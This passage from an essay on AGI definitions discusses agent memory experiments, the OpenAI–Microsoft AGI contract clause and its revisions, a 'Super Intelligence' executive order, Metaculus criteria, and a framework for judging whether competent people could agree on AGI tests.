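The search did badly on revised facts because it returned the old and new values together without showing which was current. In 55 of these tasks the correct value was among the results, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The true number is probably a little higher than 30, because the checking program sometimes missed values that the agent had used in a different format. Adding the search to the list of facts made the agent worse at these tasks in all three kinds of work, because the search brought back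 outdated values that the list had removed. The bookkeeper would also be acting on outdated information if she followed her forty sandwich bills.

Most of these results come from small models, and stronger ones may use what they retrieve more sensibly. But GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also unreliable with search, and a brief check with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern. The experiment is strong evidence that how a system selects and updates its memories matters as much as how many it has.

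*RPMem* (2026) reports an experiment in which a condensed memory worked better than a complete one. Its system learns to compress earlier sessions into a compact memory and updates it as a user's preferences change. On questions about those preferences, five language models scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher with this memory than with no history or the full history, whichever was better. Answering questions about preferences is much simpler than doing a job, but the result fits Patel's view that learning is partly compression.

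*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to real work. More than fifty professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 occupational roles. Each task is a series of five assignments in the same job, and the later ones draw on what the agent should have learned earlier, such as a client's preferences, a useful procedure or a mistake to avoid. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The models' weights stay fixed, but each agent keeps its notes and other saved state from task to task.

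The best system, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and finished all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks, counting a second attempt at each failed level after detailed feedback. Across the 17 combinations of model and harness, feedback and the second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. This gain doesn't measure the value of memory, because the agents kept their saved state in both conditions.

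The totals also understate how well the best system did on individual assignments. An agent with a steady 75% chance of passing each level it reached would finish 24% of the ladders (0.75^5) and pass 46% of all levels, which is close to the actual results. So the best system probably passed about three in four of the assignments it reached. That is respectable for a single assignment, but the agent had notes and feedback, and most managers would worry about an employee who failed a quarter of assignments under those conditions.

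### Would memory complete a system that is already general?

Defenders of perfect memory can accept all of this and reply that they want to add memory to models that already reason well, not to build a system out of memory alone. The model would supply the bookkeeper's judgement and the new component her recall.

Muehlhauser used a similar idea when he listed near-perfect memory among the reasons an AGI could prepare so quickly for his vocational exams. But in his essay for MIRI, he made this claim only about a system that already has the general intelligence the exams are supposed to detect. He did not suggest that memory would produce a general learner, only that it would speed one up.

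The reply is right about Molaison. His reasoning was intact, and with his memory restored he could presumably have gone back to ordinary work. Language models look similar in some respects. They adapt quickly within a session and lose what they learned when it ends, as Patel found with his essays. The best evidence that missing memory can hide an existing ability is Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

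That leap took place within single games with fixed rules, however, and a job goes on for months. One proposal is to make the context window long enough to hold everything a new employee sees in the first six months, or about 1,000 working hours. Patel estimates that an hour of video takes about a million tokens, so video of all those hours would take about a billion. At Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token, that comes to 320 terabytes for one worker. A job done entirely in text would need a tiny fraction of this, and engineers have found ways to store sessions more compactly, so size may not be a lasting obstacle. But Amodei told Patel that models can get worse when a session runs longer than those they trained on, and Mishra and Mishra's agents failed to use facts from transcripts much shorter than six months.

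The alternative is to move what the model learned in a session into its weights, but training needs far more examples than one job provides. Patel mentions a programming assistant that learns from its users, but it learns only to predict which suggested edits people accept, and it has over 400 million requests a day to learn from. A bookkeeper has to learn how a particular firm works from a few thousand invoices.

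Patel describes two ideas for getting round this. In self-distillation, engineers train the ordinary model to match the predictions of a copy that has just been through a long session, so that it learns what the copy learned without memorising the whole transcript. In what he calls dreaming, the model builds a simulation of the work and practises in it many times. He considers dreaming much more speculative, because a simulated office is far harder to build than a simulated game. Either method would be continual learning without requiring the system to remember everything.

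So the reply shows that memory could be the last thing some system lacks, and this may be true of the next generation of language models, but it doesn't show that perfect memory is what such a system would need. People forget most of what happens to them at work and manage with calendars, files and a good sense of what to write down. To do a job, a system has to keep what later work depends on, such as a promise to a customer, the reason for an odd entry in the accounts or a correction it has already been given. It also has to recognise when one of these applies and when it has gone out of date, and storing more doesn't provide that ability.

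Testers could use the job test to check whether a system learns from its records and whether it does more than match new cases to old ones. After ten weeks, they could give the same new assignments to the system with all its records and to a fresh copy with none. If the experienced system needed as much help as the fresh one, its records would have been no use. They could also change one of the firm's rules in the sixth week without saying which past cases it affected. A system that had been matching new cases to old ones would carry on as before, while a good new hire would ask which of last month's decisions still held.

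## Who decides that the bar has been met

Even in a ten-week trial with a rule change in the middle, someone has to judge the work. That person may have an interest in the result, since a developer may win a customer if the system passes, and a sceptic who has spent years predicting failure may be embarrassed. The decision can also affect commercial rights. For almost seven years, Microsoft's contractual rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI existed.

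### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing but thought that building a product would change its focus. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) that OpenAI planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". AGI would stay outside the deal. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. It defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

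Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology by deciding that the technology had reached AGI. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, presumably because AGI seemed remote. The Charter's vague wording gave them little protection, because Microsoft would have struggled to prove that a declaration of AGI was wrong.

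Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by early 2023, and that its planning documents set a target return of $92 billion. The companies' agreement that year reportedly used a different measure of AGI. Willison quotes an account of documents obtained by The Information, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only once it had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

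This is a sensible term for an investor, since Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI was able to pay what it owed, but as a definition of AGI it measures the wrong thing. A program that could only design drugs would qualify if it could earn $10 billion a year for ten years, while a system that could do every job might not if competition from equally good systems pushed its price down to the cost of running it. Because a system need only be "able to generate" the profits, somebody also has to forecast them, and that person would probably work for Microsoft or OpenAI.

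In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). A declaration would also have less effect than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner. But a verified declaration would still end OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

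Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, which reduced the conflict but did not remove it. If a verdict had let OpenAI keep $10 billion that it would otherwise have paid Microsoft, Microsoft's stake might have gained about $2.7 billion in value, leaving Microsoft about $7.3 billion worse off. Because the two companies' interests still differed this much, bringing in outsiders was a clear improvement.

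OpenAI named neither the panel's members nor the test they would use. Experts with no money at stake still disagree about what AGI is. A panel of Agüera y Arcas, Norvig and Chen would probably have verified a declaration at once, since all three think language models already have general intelligence, while a panel of Marcus, Walsh and Capraro would probably have rejected it on the same evidence. Unless the contract gave the panel a precise definition, whoever appointed its members would largely have determined the result.

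In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their contract's definition of AGI and its process for determining whether AGI had been achieved had not changed. Two months later they removed the AGI trigger. Under the amended agreement, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032 (OpenAI, 2026). Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

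| Version | What counted as AGI | How it could find AGI too early | How it could miss AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that met the Charter's definition, in the judgement of OpenAI's board | The board wants the technology back and counts a favourable set of jobs | The board needs Microsoft's money and puts off the decision |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to earn about $100 billion for early investors | A narrow product is profitable enough | Competition removes the profit from a general one |
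| October 2025 | Whatever OpenAI declared and the panel verified | Most panel members hold a loose definition | OpenAI makes no declaration, so the panel has nothing to verify |
| April 2026 | Nothing | It can't | AGI has no effect on the contract |

Fixed dates are easier for the two companies to plan around than a verdict on whether AGI has been reached, because nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived. But using dates defeats the clause's original purpose of keeping AGI out of a commercial licence. If OpenAI built an AGI in 2027, Microsoft could keep using it for five years.

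When reporters asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to a panel, and Microsoft would have had a financial reason, worth billions of dollars, to contest it. By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, neither company had a contractual reason to check his claim.

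### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

Governments can also decide what a word means, at least for their own purposes. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The aim was to improve the public's view of the technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the order in full. In a poll the article cites, 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI.

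AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a machine that surpasses people in every field, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains. The executive order instead gives the term the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, so it includes email spam filters.

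The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects what the most advanced systems can do. No proposal seems to have become public by early December, but one may exist, since the order does not require publication, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a guide to the order by the law firm Arnold & Porter. In late November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. A binding rule would probably need a formal process and could face a free-speech challenge in court, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

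So far the change affects little except the wording of official documents. Only Congress can change the legal definition, and Arnold & Porter warn that a broader or narrower one could change which products existing laws cover. If Congress adopted a definition that fitted only the most advanced systems, a bank's existing program for scoring loan applications might fall outside AI laws that apply to it today.

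### Agreeing the terms beforehand

The AGI Society's comparison used a list of ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage made for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. A bet has an advantage over a company's announcement because the two sides want opposite results, so each has a reason to object to vague wording before signing. But opponents write careful terms only if both think they could lose. Microsoft and OpenAI also had opposite interests, but in 2019 Microsoft's executives apparently saw no need to insist on precise wording.

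The bet's weak point is that success at some of its tasks is a matter of taste. Two people may never agree on whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar, though they can agree on whether a system finished a new video game. A system needs to succeed at only eight of the ten tasks, so one disputed task need not matter, but three could decide the bet. Marcus, who judged that Astra had succeeded at one or two of the tasks, also had a stake in the result.

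Metaculus needs a rule that strangers will accept, because its users forecast the date of the first general AI system and the site later scores them. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions meant to expose it and can send text, images and sound.
- It assembles a detailed model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari, from the instructions.
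- It averages at least 90% on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of programming problems of job-interview difficulty on its first attempt.

The 75% minimum prevents a high average from hiding a low score in one subject. A system that scored 95% in 56 subjects and 40% in the other would average 94% and still fail. The last two conditions are easy to check because a program can mark the answers. The first depends more on judges, and someone must decide whether a different model car would be acceptable.

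People could agree fairly well on whether a system had met Metaculus's conditions. They would have less reason to agree that it was AGI, because none of the conditions involves learning a job or doing one for months. The exam and programming problems are also public, so a model may have trained on the answers. Metaculus could replace them with secret ones, but that would change the question after people had made their forecasts.

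### A framework for judging definitions

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026), J. E. Aguilera Briones proposes five questions to ask about any definition of AGI before relying on it.

1. Could competent people agree on the outcome of a test based on it?
2. Does it require breadth across very different fields, fixed in advance?
3. Does it state whether the system must act on its own?
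4. Does it specify the standard, such as which humans the system has to match?
5. Does the same rule give comparable results over time, with any changes applying only to later cases?

Each of the five answers is low, partial or high. Aguilera Briones does not add them up, because a total would hide where a definition is weak. The Charter's definition gets "partial" on all five. The common claim that AI is AGI because it outperforms humans at some set of tasks gets "low" for breadth, autonomy and the standard of comparison, since whoever makes the claim can choose both the tasks and the humans.

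A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal and who may change the rules. A definition written by an interested party can still be correct, but it deserves suspicion, as does a technically sound safety standard written by the company it regulates. Moving the decision from a foreign company to a national ministry doesn't solve the problem, because the ministry may have interests of its own. In the American order, for example, an administration that wanted AI to sound better chose the new name for it.

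To see how much the choice of definition matters, Aguilera Briones used several definitions to assess the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under definitions based on performance at chosen tasks. It did not support the claim under definitions based on levels of ability, psychological tests or efficient learning. The claim could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI could replace workers.

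The framework's questions are useful, but its scores are the judgement of one person, Aguilera Briones, who chose the definitions, wrote the scoring rules and applied them. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that independent scorers still need to try the rules, so nobody yet knows whether competent people would agree on the results.

### Could competent people agree on the outcome?

Testers should agree fairly easily on scores for the ten-domain profile of mental abilities, because Hendrycks and colleagues give pass marks or sample questions for most parts. But only a score of 100% counts as AGI, so a single disputed item could decide whether an almost perfect system qualifies. If the profile had fifty separate items and two testers agreed on each one 98% of the time, their totals would rarely differ by more than a few points, but they would agree on all fifty items only about 36% of the time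 (0.98^50).

A program counts the moves in ARC Prize's games, so people can agree almost completely on the scores. Nobody disputed Astra's scores, but people did dispute which harness was the right one and what a perfect score would mean. ARC Prize treats a high score as necessary for AGI but not sufficient, so competent people could agree that a system had failed. The definition based on efficient learning, however, sets no agreed point at which a system has succeeded.

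The job test has such a point if testers choose a pass mark before the first draw, for example 80% of the occupations on the list. Agreeing on each job is harder, because people have to judge whether a report or a kitchen is good enough. The Remote Labor Index can't show how often they would agree on borderline work, since almost every product in it failed. If judges split on ten jobs in a hundred, one panel might count 74 passes and another 84, and only the second would announce AGI. Both panels would reach the same verdict on a system that passed 30 jobs or 97.

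If only the judges know the projects before the trial, outsiders have to trust that the projects were fair. Publishing the projects, the finished work and the logs afterwards would let a second panel mark the work again. The judges should get the same fee whatever the result. Someone who expects the system to pass and someone who expects it to fail should both approve the rules.

The rules should cover results close to the pass mark. A sample of a hundred jobs has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a result of 78% would not show whether the system meets a mark of 80%. The testers could commit in advance to drawing another three hundred jobs after such a result, which would cut the margin to about five points.
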